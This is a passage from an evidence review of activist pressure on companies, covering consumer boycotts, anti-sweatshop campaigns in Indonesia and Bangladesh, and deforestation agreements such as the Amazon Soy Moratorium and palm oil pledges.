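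Activists also choose their targets. King compared boycotted companies with the 500 largest public companies in the United States and found that the most admired companies, and those boycotted before, were more likely to face a boycott. This only partly fits the prediction by Abito and colleagues, since admired companies may be sensitive about their reputation but do not have a weak one. King's share-price and coverage results changed little after a statistical correction for target selection, but that correction cannot show how often boycotts would succeed against companies that activists avoid because they expect to lose.

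The data also leave out companies that gave in early to avoid a boycott, and it is not clear whether these missing victories outnumber the missing failures.

Even a correct success rate would not show how much boycotts accomplish, because the data include no similar companies that faced the same complaint without a boycott. Toyota, for example, might have withdrawn an embarrassing advertisement after a few angry phone calls. The data also record only whether a company conceded, not whether it followed through.

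*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon, 2016) suggests that protest works best in combination with other pressures. The study compared broader corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s to identify which combinations of conditions accompanied success. Far-reaching protest helped activists when the company was highly visible and the campaign also had supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. The Brent Spar campaign had all of these. Several other combinations also accompanied success, so no single one was necessary.

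### How companies answer without conceding

A company worried about its image can try to improve that image without changing the practice being protested. In 1990 Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring programmes the group considered violent, sexual and anti-Christian. After two months, Burger King ran newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television."

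Companies facing a boycott may publicise their charitable giving, environmental work or commitment to accepted values, often without mentioning the boycott. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, call these statements prosocial claims. Such claims surround the bad news with good news, while a direct rebuttal would repeat the accusation and suggest that it deserved an answer.

McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies made more prosocial claims afterwards. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had made many such claims before. But companies with both a high reputation and a long record of prosocial claims were less likely to respond at all, which McDonnell and King attribute to the companies' belief that their record already protected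 them.

Media attention therefore makes companies more likely to concede to campaigners, but it also encourages them to spend more on publicity that changes nothing. The study shows that companies use this tactic, but not whether it persuades the public.

Some companies join the activists. According to strategy+business' *When Companies Become Social Activists*, Nordstrom, H&M and other retailers joined a PETA boycott in 2004 over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry. A retailer that does this can present itself as helping to fix the problem while its suppliers pay for most of the changes.

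A defensive response can have unintended consequences. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They found that companies facing frequent boycotts were more likely to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. Companies that had taken these steps became more receptive to later challenges.

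McDonnell and colleagues measured receptiveness by how companies responded to shareholder resolutions on social issues. A company that receives one can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, for permission to exclude it, let shareholders vote on it, or agree to enough of the demand that the sponsors withdraw it. Until 2009 the regulator allowed companies to exclude resolutions that asked for assessments of environmental risk, and Mead Corporation excluded one in 2001. General Electric allowed a vote on an environmental resolution in 1998, although it could probably have kept it off the ballot. Gillette conceded to one in 2003 before it reached a vote.

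Reports and board committees give critics ways to challenge a company. To write a report, staff have to collect information about the company's conduct, and outsiders can compare that conduct with its stated priorities. Independent directors on the committee can ask why the two differ. A company that creates a committee to quiet its critics may therefore find that some directors side with them.

If this is right, counting concessions within six months misses part of what boycotts achieve, because a failed campaign may make the next one easier. Shareholder resolutions can also influence companies without passing. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes a 2011 resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups. Shareholders voted it down, but it won enough support to get the company's attention, and within two years McDonald's was using paper cups in its American restaurants.

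The study is less convincing on cause and effect. Social responsibility reports and committees became more common among these large companies over the period, so some of the boycotted companies would have adopted them anyway. A new chief executive who cared about social issues might also have both introduced the report and accepted the resolutions. Receptiveness may not last, since McDonnell and colleagues mention evidence that companies were excluding more resolutions by 2008. They suggest that some newly receptive companies may have done this in response to the flood of proposals they then received.

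### Losing political friends

A damaged image can also make a company less welcome among politicians. In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, McDonnell and Werner (2015) studied the donations that companies make to American election campaigns through their political action committees. After a boycott, the targeted companies gave less, and politicians refunded a larger share of what they did give.

McDonnell and Werner attribute this to "associative risk", a politician's fear of being harmed by ties to an unpopular company. The refunds are stronger evidence than a drop in donations, because a company might donate less to save money or avoid attention, but the politician decides whether to give a refund, and candidates rarely like to return money. A later version of their research reports that boycotted companies also received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.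 It finds that the damage depended on media attention, the political prominence of the issue and the company's status.

Losing politicians' support could hurt some companies more than the boycott itself. A defence contractor or a drug company has little to fear from shoppers but a lot to lose in Washington. However, the evidence is mainly about visible relationships. Brooks, in *Q&A*, notes that boycotts can make politicians back away from a business "at least publicly," but a politician who returns a company's donation may still talk to the company in private.

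### Frequent boycotts and social media

King's boycott data end in 2005, before people commonly organised boycotts on social media. In 2011 he expected new technology to help activists, because it let them broadcast their own messages and forced newspapers to compete with blogs. By 2017 he had doubts. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that he had never seen so many boycotts announced in such a short time, and wondered whether their effect was weakening because the public cannot follow any one controversy for long. He suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out."

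This worry is plausible, but the decline has not been measured. It fits the war-of-attrition model, in which a company has more reason to resist if it expects the activists to give up soon. It also fits King's own finding that investors react badly when coverage accumulates. A hundred boycotts that each hold attention for a day might do less damage than one that stays in the news for a month.

Boycotts also come from different political sides. Strategy+business' *Boycotts unsettle boards* describes a set of boycotts of which almost half were broadly liberal, about 16 percent conservative and 34 percent neutral. A company that concedes to one side may therefore offend the other.

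A boycott can also prompt a "buycott", in which supporters deliberately buy from the company under attack. In Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, the marketing professor Anna Tuchman says that buycotts are becoming more common. Earlier research mostly looked at boycotts alone. If a company loses some customers and gains others, its total sales may barely change even though many people are buying differently. Managers who look only at the total would then see little reason to concede, and a researcher with the same figures could wrongly conclude that nobody had joined the boycott.

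## Pressure on brands to change their suppliers' factories: the anti-sweatshop campaigns

Most research on boycotts stops once the company has given in or refused. Researchers can trace what happened after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s because the Indonesian government collected wage data from nearly every factory with more than 20 workers. The best-known target was Nike, which designs and markets shoes but leaves other firms to make them. By the mid-2000s, Nike had about 24,000 employees of its own, while its suppliers' factories employed more than 600,000 people in 51 countries (Locke, Qin and Brause, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, 2006).

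Nike was partly a secondary target, because the low pay and dangerous conditions were at factories it did not own. But the prices it paid and the deadlines it set helped determine those conditions, so campaigners held it responsible.

### From the campaign to the factory floor

Much of the early attention came from Jeff Ballinger, an American activist who had studied Nike's Indonesian workers with US government grants. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, trace the publicity from his short article in *Harper's* in 1992 to a CBS report in 1993 and critical pieces in the *New York Times* and *The Economist* in 1994. Boycotts spread to hundreds of college campuses. A factory that makes unbranded shirts may treat its workers worse without drawing any press coverage.

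Nike and other brands responded with codes of conduct, which set rules for suppliers on matters such as pay, working hours, safety and child labour. Codes and other remedies designed by brands can fail to give workers what they want. Inside Indonesia's *Corporate social responsibility?* describes how Teten Masduki, an Indonesian legal advocate, turned down a leading role in running a clinic because protesting workers at a Levi's subcontractor wanted its managers to bargain with them. Codes also multiplied, and in 2003 a World Bank study estimated that there were more than 1,000. A factory supplying several brands had to satisfy all their codes at once. Some codes specified the exact position of fire extinguishers, so managers moved them depending on whose auditor was coming.

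Brands then had to find out whether suppliers obeyed. The auditors often worked for the brand, or for a firm that the brand or the factory paid, and a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Locke and colleagues cite the scandal over an Ernst & Young audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam as an example. They also note that some auditors were experienced professionals, but others were recent graduates whose main qualification was a foreign language or a passion for labour rights.

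Even an accurate audit helps only if the factory then changes. A manager who could lose orders over a bad report may hide violations. Others want to comply but run their factories too badly to do so, or fear that higher costs will drive the buyer away. That fear is reasonable. Nike, for example, moved its orders from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan as costs rose, and later urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam.

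### Wages in Indonesia

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases at the Indonesian factories that activists targeted. Two earlier papers by the same economists, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004) and the 2005 article, explain the method in detail. They used the government's annual survey of manufacturers, which covered about 13,000 plants in 1990, and stopped at 1996 because the 1997 financial crisis disrupted the years that followed.

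Activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear, the industries that supplied Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Harrison and Scorse therefore compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in those industries with similar plants in others. The table shows production workers' average yearly pay, in 1996 dollars, and their average number per plant.

| Type of plant | Pay, 1990 | Pay, 1996 | Workers, 1990 | Workers, 1996 |
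|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters, targeted industries | $623 | $886 | 404 | 766 |
| Exporters, other industries | $824 | $905 | 400 | 297 |
| Foreign-owned, targeted industries | $756 | $967 | 738 | 1,127 |
| Foreign-owned, other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | 289 | 354 |

Pay at exporters in the targeted industries rose by $263, compared with $81 at other exporters. The difference of $182 is a first estimate of the campaigns' effect on pay. Among foreign-owned plants, the difference was $110 and not statistically significant.

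Wages were also rising because Indonesia had roughly doubled its real minimum wage after the US government threatened to withdraw trade privileges over labour rights. To separate this effect from that of the campaigns, Harrison and Scorse used the fact that the minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, while activists targeted only a few industries. For each plant, they calculated how far its 1990 wage fell short of the 1996 minimum, counting the gap as zero if the plant already paid more. Across all plants, each extra 1 percent of gap was associated with about 0.5 percent more wage growth. Since the average gap was about 50 percent, the higher minimum raised real wages by about 25 percent.

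The campaign's effect is the extra growth that remains in the targeted plants after this calculation. It was 9 to 14 percent in the simplest version, and 12 to 17 percentage points once the economists allowed for differences in plant size, equipment and workers' education. They also compared plants within the targeted industries. In districts where activists had focused their efforts, real wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants rose 20 to 25 percent more than at similar plants elsewhere. That comparison includes all such plants in those districts, even those that did not supply any of the three brands.

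A boom in shoe exports probably does not explain the pattern, because it should have raised skilled workers' pay too, and Harrison and Scorse found no extra increase for them. The result also remained when they controlled for growth in output and productivity. Employers did not offset the cost by cutting other benefits.

The 2004 paper also shows how the campaigns worked. All of the extra wage growth at targeted exporters came from greater compliance with the minimum wage. Ignoring any change in the number of workers, a profit-seeking employer obeys a minimum wage law when

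expected penalty ÷ number of workers > minimum wage − wage it would otherwise pay

In the mid-1990s, the Indonesian fine for paying less than the minimum wage was about $50. A plant that underpaid 500 workers by $100 a year each would save $50,000, so the fine was hardly a deterrent. Bad publicity and a lost contract with Nike would have been a much larger penalty. The campaigns were in effect enforcing a law that the state had passed and then largely neglected. In 1995, fewer than 40 percent of domestically owned firms paid their production workers an average wage above the minimum.

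In the 2010 version, the higher wages came with lower investment and profits at targeted firms, and smaller plants became more likely to close. The 2004 version found more closures among exporters with at least 100 workers, and no link between those closures and higher wages, so it is unclear which plants the campaigns put at risk. The burden on the brands was light, because labour in developing countries made up about 4 percent of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe. Doubling wages would have added less than $4.

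### What Nike's audits achieved

Nike's later experience was less encouraging. Locke and colleagues analysed its audits of more than 800 suppliers between 1998 and 2005, when Nike put considerable money and staff into monitoring, and concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited improvements. Conditions improved significantly where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise quality and efficiency.

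This can be reconciled with the Indonesian result. A wage below the legal minimum is fairly easy to detect and cheap for a large brand to correct. Excessive overtime is harder to correct because the brand's own orders often cause it. If a buyer changes a design late or wants a shipment sooner, the factory may have to keep people working longer than the buyer's code allows. Nike sold 175 styles of shoe in 1980 and offered almost 1,200 in its spring 2000 collection, which probably made production harder to plan. Buyers also push prices down while asking for better conditions. Ballinger complained in Inside Indonesia that suppliers would never address workers' concerns as long as big buyers were squeezing them.

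Nike tried to deal with part of this by promoting lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and delay. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 of its clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Factories that adopted the method broke labour standards 15 percentage points less often, mainly the standards on wages and working hours. Health and safety did not improve. A better-run production line may need less overtime, but safety measures such as fire exits have to be added separately.

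Audits also seem to work better when orders depend on them. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) summarises a study by Amengual and Distelhorst of suppliers to the clothing company Gap, in which a failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. Many codes carried no such threat, and even when one did, the brand could decide not to act on it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

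In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Many large buyers of Bangladeshi garments were already monitoring their suppliers under their own codes. After the disaster, European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. Several American retailers refused to sign because unions were parties to it and it subjected buyers to legally binding arbitration. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

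The main thing the Accord adds to a voluntary code is arbitration. A brand that ignores its own code risks embarrassment, but the Accord is a contract, so unions can take a brand that breaks it to an arbitrator even after press coverage has faded. The Accord also replaced separate audits with one programme of safety inspections and follow-up checks on repairs, and it publishes each factory's progress. It gives workers safety training and a way to complain. Together the Accord and the Alliance oversaw 60 to 70 percent of the country's garment industry, leaving the rest to the government.

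The Alliance was also strict with factories. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Target and Gap, bought from between 600 and 700 factories, and any factory that failed to comply lost the business of all 29. The Alliance suspended 179 factories this way. A scheme without unions or arbitration can therefore have real power over suppliers, but it has no outside party that can make the buyers keep their own commitments.

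IndustriALL, one of the global union federations that signed the Accord, argues that binding agreements work where voluntary codes do not. It is an interested party, and its claim is hard to test because the Accord and the Alliance started in the same year and the government was also repairing factories. In its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*, the International Accord, as the scheme is now called, credits its members and partners with safety improvements at more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh. It also acknowledges that hundreds of factories have yet to fix all the hazards inspectors found.

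A binding agreement also lasts only for its term. The brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023, but according to IndustriALL, the negotiations were sometimes precarious and some brands left. Activists had to press for a successor that kept brands legally liable before the 2021 renewal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021). The 2023 agreement runs for three years and renews automatically for another three. The RMG Sustainability Council, a separate body in Bangladesh, has carried out the inspections since June 2020.

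In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had signed, the most so far. They buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and, since the scheme expanded, in Pakistan. Just Style reports that the signatories also agreed to widen the complaints system to all workplace issues, with every covered factory due to be included from May 2026. But the brands' duties in Bangladesh come from a separate safety agreement, which must be renewed to continue past 31 December 2026. During 2026 the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate over it.

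Some factories in Bangladesh are still dangerous. In July 2026 government inspectors halted production at three garment factories over the safety of their buildings (Singsit, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*, 2026). In September an explosion and fire at a textile factory killed at least nine people (Singsit, *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh*, 2026). The Accord does not cover every factory in the country, so neither event proves that it has failed. Pay is also still in dispute. After protests over the minimum wage, the Clean Clothes Campaign asked all brands buying from Bangladesh to support the workers (Lawler, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*, 2026).

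### An experiment with safety committees

The best evidence on buyers' enforcement in Bangladesh comes from an experiment with the Alliance. After Rana Plaza, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted, and few complied. The Alliance decided to enforce the law itself, and Boudreau arranged for it to take the factories in random order. In 2017 and 2018, 41 factories received some training and six months of close monitoring, while 43 others waited. The Alliance helped to fund the research but had no right to review or block it.

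Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories typically differ from one another), and an index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16. Both improvements are small. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15 percent. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, which Boudreau attributes to better reporting.

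Wages and employment showed no sign of falling. A few months after the close monitoring ended, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Well-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction, so pressure from buyers may help least in the factories with the weakest managers. The study cannot show whether the committees prevented deaths, because no one died at these factories during the experiment. It also did not test arbitration or any other feature specific to the Accord.

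### Do campaigns cost workers their jobs?

Some economists object that campaigns like these hurt the people they are meant to help. Jagdish Bhagwati of Columbia University has argued that higher labour costs may lead companies to employ fewer people, leaving the rest with worse jobs or none. The *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof argued that poor countries need more sweatshops, because factory work is a way out of rural poverty.

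Harrison and Scorse found that the objection applied to the minimum wage, which reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but they found no such loss from the campaigns. As the table shows, targeted exporters nearly doubled their average workforce, and growth at the surviving plants made up for the closures. But these industries were expanding quickly and might have grown even faster without the campaigns. Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, concludes that activism did reduce employment at multinational companies in Indonesia, and that earlier studies missed this because they compared firms that differed in important ways. The wage gains are therefore better established than the claim that they caused no job losses.

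The estimates for Bangladesh are more alarming. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares the country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Bangladesh before the Rana Plaza collapse. It estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. In an industry with four to five million workers, that would mean more than 1.5 million fewer jobs. However, these estimates cover the whole reaction to the collapse. Western governments withdrew trade benefits, and some buyers may have left because of the collapse itself. Some of the lost factories were presumably unsafe and should have closed. The two safety agreements probably account for only part of the loss, but even a small part would be serious.

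Boudreau's finding of no job losses is not conclusive, because a committee is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory and the experiment lasted less than a year. She cites research on Costa Rica by Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues, which found that when multinationals enforced standards, the affected suppliers sold less and employed fewer people, but their workers earned more and the country as a whole benefited. Harrison and Scorse expected campaigns to be less effective in industries with thin profit margins and no famous brands.

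How much a lost factory job matters also depends on what else the worker could do. The economists Chris Blattman and Stefan Dercon studied factory jobs in Ethiopia and found that young people used them as a fallback when better informal work fell through, and that most soon quit. The jobs also carried serious health risks, and workers still reported the effects months after leaving.

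## Pressure on the buyers of timber, soy and palm oil

Like the factories that made Nike's shoes, the people who clear tropical forest rarely have a brand to protect. More than 40,000 farms in the Brazilian Amazon grow soy, mostly for animal feed, but their crop reaches the world's shoppers through only a few trading companies. According to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), the traders that joined a single agreement bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy.

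Forest campaigners put pressure on traders and retailers as secondary targets, to influence the farmers who supply them. The campaigners have few companies to persuade, and if nearly every trader refuses to buy from a farmer, the farmer has almost nowhere else to sell. If only one trader refused, the farmer would sell to another.

### Timber and certification

The Rainforest Action Network began campaigning against Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, in 1997. Home Depot was the world's largest lumber retailer and sold wood from old-growth forests. In August 1999 it pledged to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. Its main rival, Lowe's, announced a similar policy a year later.

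These retailers needed a way to tell acceptable wood from the rest. In 1993, environmental groups, timber businesses and community representatives founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for logging. Auditors inspect the forest, and further checks follow the wood through sawmills and wholesalers to the shop. The forest owner usually pays the auditor, so certification has the same conflict of interest as factory audits.

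The measured effect of certification on forests is mixed. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no detectable effect in Mexico. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, where deforestation was already a smaller problem. A retailer can keep its promise by buying from well-run forests there, while loggers in the tropics sell to other buyers.

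### How the Amazon Soy Moratorium worked

The soy traders went further than the timber retailers because nearly all of them adopted the same rule at once. In April 2006 Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, which traced soy from newly cleared land through a port owned by the American trader Cargill to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's sided with Greenpeace and joined other food companies in Europe in pressing the traders to act. In July 2006 Abiove, the trade association of Brazil's soy processors and traders, announced with the grain exporters' association that for two years their members would not buy soy from newly deforested Amazon land.

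Under the Amazon soy moratorium, traders would neither buy nor finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cutoff date, even if the farmer had cleared it legally. The original cutoff was July 2006. The parties later moved it to 22 July 2008, a date that Brazil's Forest Code also uses, which in effect exempted land cleared in the two years between. They renewed the moratorium several times, and in 2016 they agreed to continue it with no fixed end date, until public protection of the forest was good enough to replace it.

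Enforcement relied on yearly satellite maps of deforestation from Brazil's space agency, INPE. The Soy Working Group, which included the traders and environmental groups such as Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, compared those maps with satellite images of where soy was growing. If soy appeared on land cleared after the cutoff, the farm went on a list and the traders stopped buying from it. Because one system covered the whole industry, no trader had to build its own, and none lost a supplier to a rival by obeying the rule.

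Farmers could also obey the soy moratorium fairly cheaply. Rausch and colleagues estimate that 97,000 to 150,000 square kilometres of Amazon land suitable for soy had already been deforested before the cutoff. Soy farmers expanded onto this land, mostly old cattle pasture, and the area under soy more than tripled.

### What happened to the forest

In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) used satellite maps to see what had covered the land before farmers planted soy. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of new soy in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent. In the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest, where the moratorium did not apply, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation between 2007 and 2013.

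In Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally during the soy moratorium, but the traders excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium's rules. Farmers evidently took the traders' rule more seriously than the government's. The gap also reflects a loophole. The moratorium covered only land where soy was growing, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle on one part of a farm and sell soy from another.

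These figures cannot show how much forest the moratorium saved, because some of the forest that farmers left standing would have survived without it. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, but in those years the government also expanded satellite monitoring, fined more landowners and created new reserves.

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) uses a triple-differences model to try to separate the moratorium's effect from that of public enforcement. The model compares deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. The invented figures below, which give the percentage of forest cleared each year, show how the calculation works.

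| Land | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, suitable for soy | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Amazon, unsuitable | 2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Cerrado, suitable for soy | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Cerrado, unsuitable | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.7 points more on soy land than on other land. Stricter policing that treated all land alike cannot explain this difference. A drop in the soy price could, but it would also affect soy land in the Cerrado, where the extra fall was only 0.1 points. Subtracting that 0.1 from the 0.7 leaves 0.6 points as the effect of the moratorium.

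With the real data, Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the effect was 0.66 percentage points a year, plus or minus 0.32. Over the first ten years, that amounts to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest (range 9,000 to 27,000), an area slightly smaller than Wales. Rausch and colleagues express the same estimate as a 35 percent reduction in deforestation in areas at risk from soy, and note that much of the benefit came outside soy farms. Speculators had less to gain from clearing forest that could never become a soy field.

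This is good evidence that the moratorium worked, though not that it would have worked alone. Heilmayr and colleagues concluded that it depended on the government's satellite monitoring and its register of rural properties, which let traders link a cleared field to the person selling the crop. The method would also overstate the moratorium's effect if the government concentrated its inspectors on the parts of the Amazon where soy was spreading. Gibbs and Rausch worked on both studies and on the 2026 article, so much of this evidence comes from the same small group of researchers.

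### Leakage to the Cerrado and to cattle pasture

Leakage is the movement of a harmful practice to companies or places that an agreement does not cover. A trader that refused soy from newly cleared fields in the Amazon could still buy it from newly cleared fields in the Cerrado. Environmental groups asked the traders for years to extend the moratorium to the Cerrado, but the traders declined.

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model to estimate that clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation that such policies prevent. Leakage to other countries was insignificant, because the displaced production went mainly to existing farmland in the United States. Applied to the 18,000 square kilometres above, these percentages would leave a net saving of roughly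 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, though this is a crude calculation because it combines two studies with different methods.

Leakage also complicates the triple-differences estimate. If farmers moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, they increased clearing in the comparison region, which would make the moratorium look more effective than it was.

Leakage can also happen through cattle ranching. When soy farmers buy old pasture, ranchers can use the money to buy cheaper forest land further out and clear it. The soy still counts as deforestation-free. In *Statistical confirmation of indirect land use change in the Brazilian Amazon*, Arima, Richards and colleagues (2011) estimated that if 10 percent less soy had replaced old pasture between 2003 and 2008, deforestation in heavily forested counties would have been as much as 40 percent lower. Most of that period predates the cutoff, so the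 estimate does not measure leakage from the moratorium itself, but the moratorium did steer farmers towards old pasture.

### How the agreement came apart

Soy growers had long objected that the moratorium was stricter than the law. The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80 percent of their land but lets them clear the rest. The traders also refused soy grown on this legally cleared land, which growers saw as foreign buyers overruling Brazilian law.

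Rausch and colleagues argue that the cost to growers was small. Soy farms had enough eligible land to expand by nearly 20 percent, and only about 600 square kilometres of forest that they could still legally clear. The researchers also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium area. They suspect that much of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit from opening up new land. The researchers are not neutral, however, since WWF-Switzerland funded the research and WWF-Brazil, where Reis works, had joined the Supreme Court case to support the moratorium.

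One of the agreement's two official opponents was CADE, Brazil's competition authority. In August 2025 its staff ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium while CADE investigated whether they were acting as a cartel. CADE's tribunal then postponed the suspension until January 2026, and the case went on hold while the Supreme Court considered it. In *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (2026), De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner criticise CADE for implying that only the state should protect the environment, though they also want the moratorium's loopholes closed.

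The other opponent was Mato Grosso, which passed a law in October 2024 against companies with such policies. The law's challengers, cited in a Supreme Court order (STF, 2025), say it denies tax incentives and public land to agricultural companies that try to avoid crops or cattle from recently deforested areas. The court suspended the law on 26 December 2024, but on 28 April 2025 the judge in charge restored the tax clause with effect from 1 January 2026 (Fachin, 2025).

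The traders therefore had eight months' notice that they would lose their tax benefits if they stayed in the moratorium. *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) links their departure to 4.7 billion reais.

Accounts differ on when the traders left, because they left in stages. A speaker at a hearing recorded by Senado Federal (2026) said that traders began to leave at the end of 2025. Abiove announced its withdrawal in early January 2026. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) quotes the governor of Mato Grosso calling it a "victory". Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that Amaggi and Glencore, which Abiove does not represent, left too. Abiove had said that individual companies could stay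 and give up the tax breaks, but by July 2026 the moratorium's website listed no signatories. January 2026 is the best single date for the collapse, since Abiove's announcement came just after the tax clause took effect.

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court gave each side part of what it wanted. Richter (2026), in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, reports that a majority held the moratorium constitutional and ordered the competition cases shelved, while three justices thought CADE should decide whether it was valid. But the court also held that states may withhold tax benefits from companies that take part, so traders may lawfully revive the agreement but could lose tax benefits in Mato Grosso if they do. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, notes that Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium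 in the past tense.

### Deforestation since the traders left

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the moratorium will cause 14,000 square kilometres of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 6,700. So far, deforestation has fallen. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) puts clearing in the Brazilian Amazon at 3,335 square kilometres for the year to July 2026. According to Só Notícias' *Mato Grosso registra redução do desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (2026), that is 41.8 percent less than the year before and the lowest since records began in 1988. Clearing in the Cerrado fell by 23.8 percent, also to a record low.

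Only about seven of those twelve months came after the exit. But Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026) gives satellite figures for January to June, after the moratorium had collapsed. Clearing fell to 1,295 square kilometres, from 2,090 in the same months of 2025.

In Mato Grosso, the most relevant state, clearing in the Amazon fell by 46.7 percent, from 1,593 to 849 square kilometres. The earlier figure was unusually high. Só Notícias' *Monitoramento anual mostra que Mato Grosso foi o único da Amazônia* (2026) reports that deforestation there had risen by 26.7 percent the year before, while it fell in every other Amazon state. The new figure is still well below the level before that rise, which works out at about 1,260 square kilometres.

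These numbers rule out an immediate surge, but they are a weak test of the forecast. The extra clearing would average 1,400 square kilometres a year, about 40 percent of the latest total, so it should eventually show up in the data. That may take time, because landowners usually clear forest some years before they plant soy on it, and they may wait to see whether the traders bring back the old cutoff. Deforestation might also have fallen further if the moratorium had survived. Federal enforcement was strong during these months, and Rausch and colleagues expect the loss of the moratorium to matter most when enforcement weakens. INPE's annual figure is also preliminary, and the final one is due in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low* (2026).

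### Palm oil

Most palm oil also passes through a small number of refiners, which buy the crop from large plantations and millions of smallholders, mainly in Indonesia and Malaysia. Greenpeace targeted Nestlé, which bought palm oil from Sinar Mas, the Indonesian group that also includes Asia Pulp & Paper. In March 2010 Greenpeace released a parody of a KitKat advertisement in which an office worker bites into an orangutan's finger. Two months later Nestlé promised to remove deforestation from its supply chain.

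In December 2013 Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, adopted a policy of "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" that also applied to its suppliers. Other refiners followed, and by 2020 companies with similar policies owned about 83 percent of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, close to the share of Amazon soy that the moratorium covered. But each palm oil company wrote its own policy and checked its own suppliers. Checking is also harder for palm oil, because a mill may mix fruit from hundreds of small farms before a refiner buys the oil.

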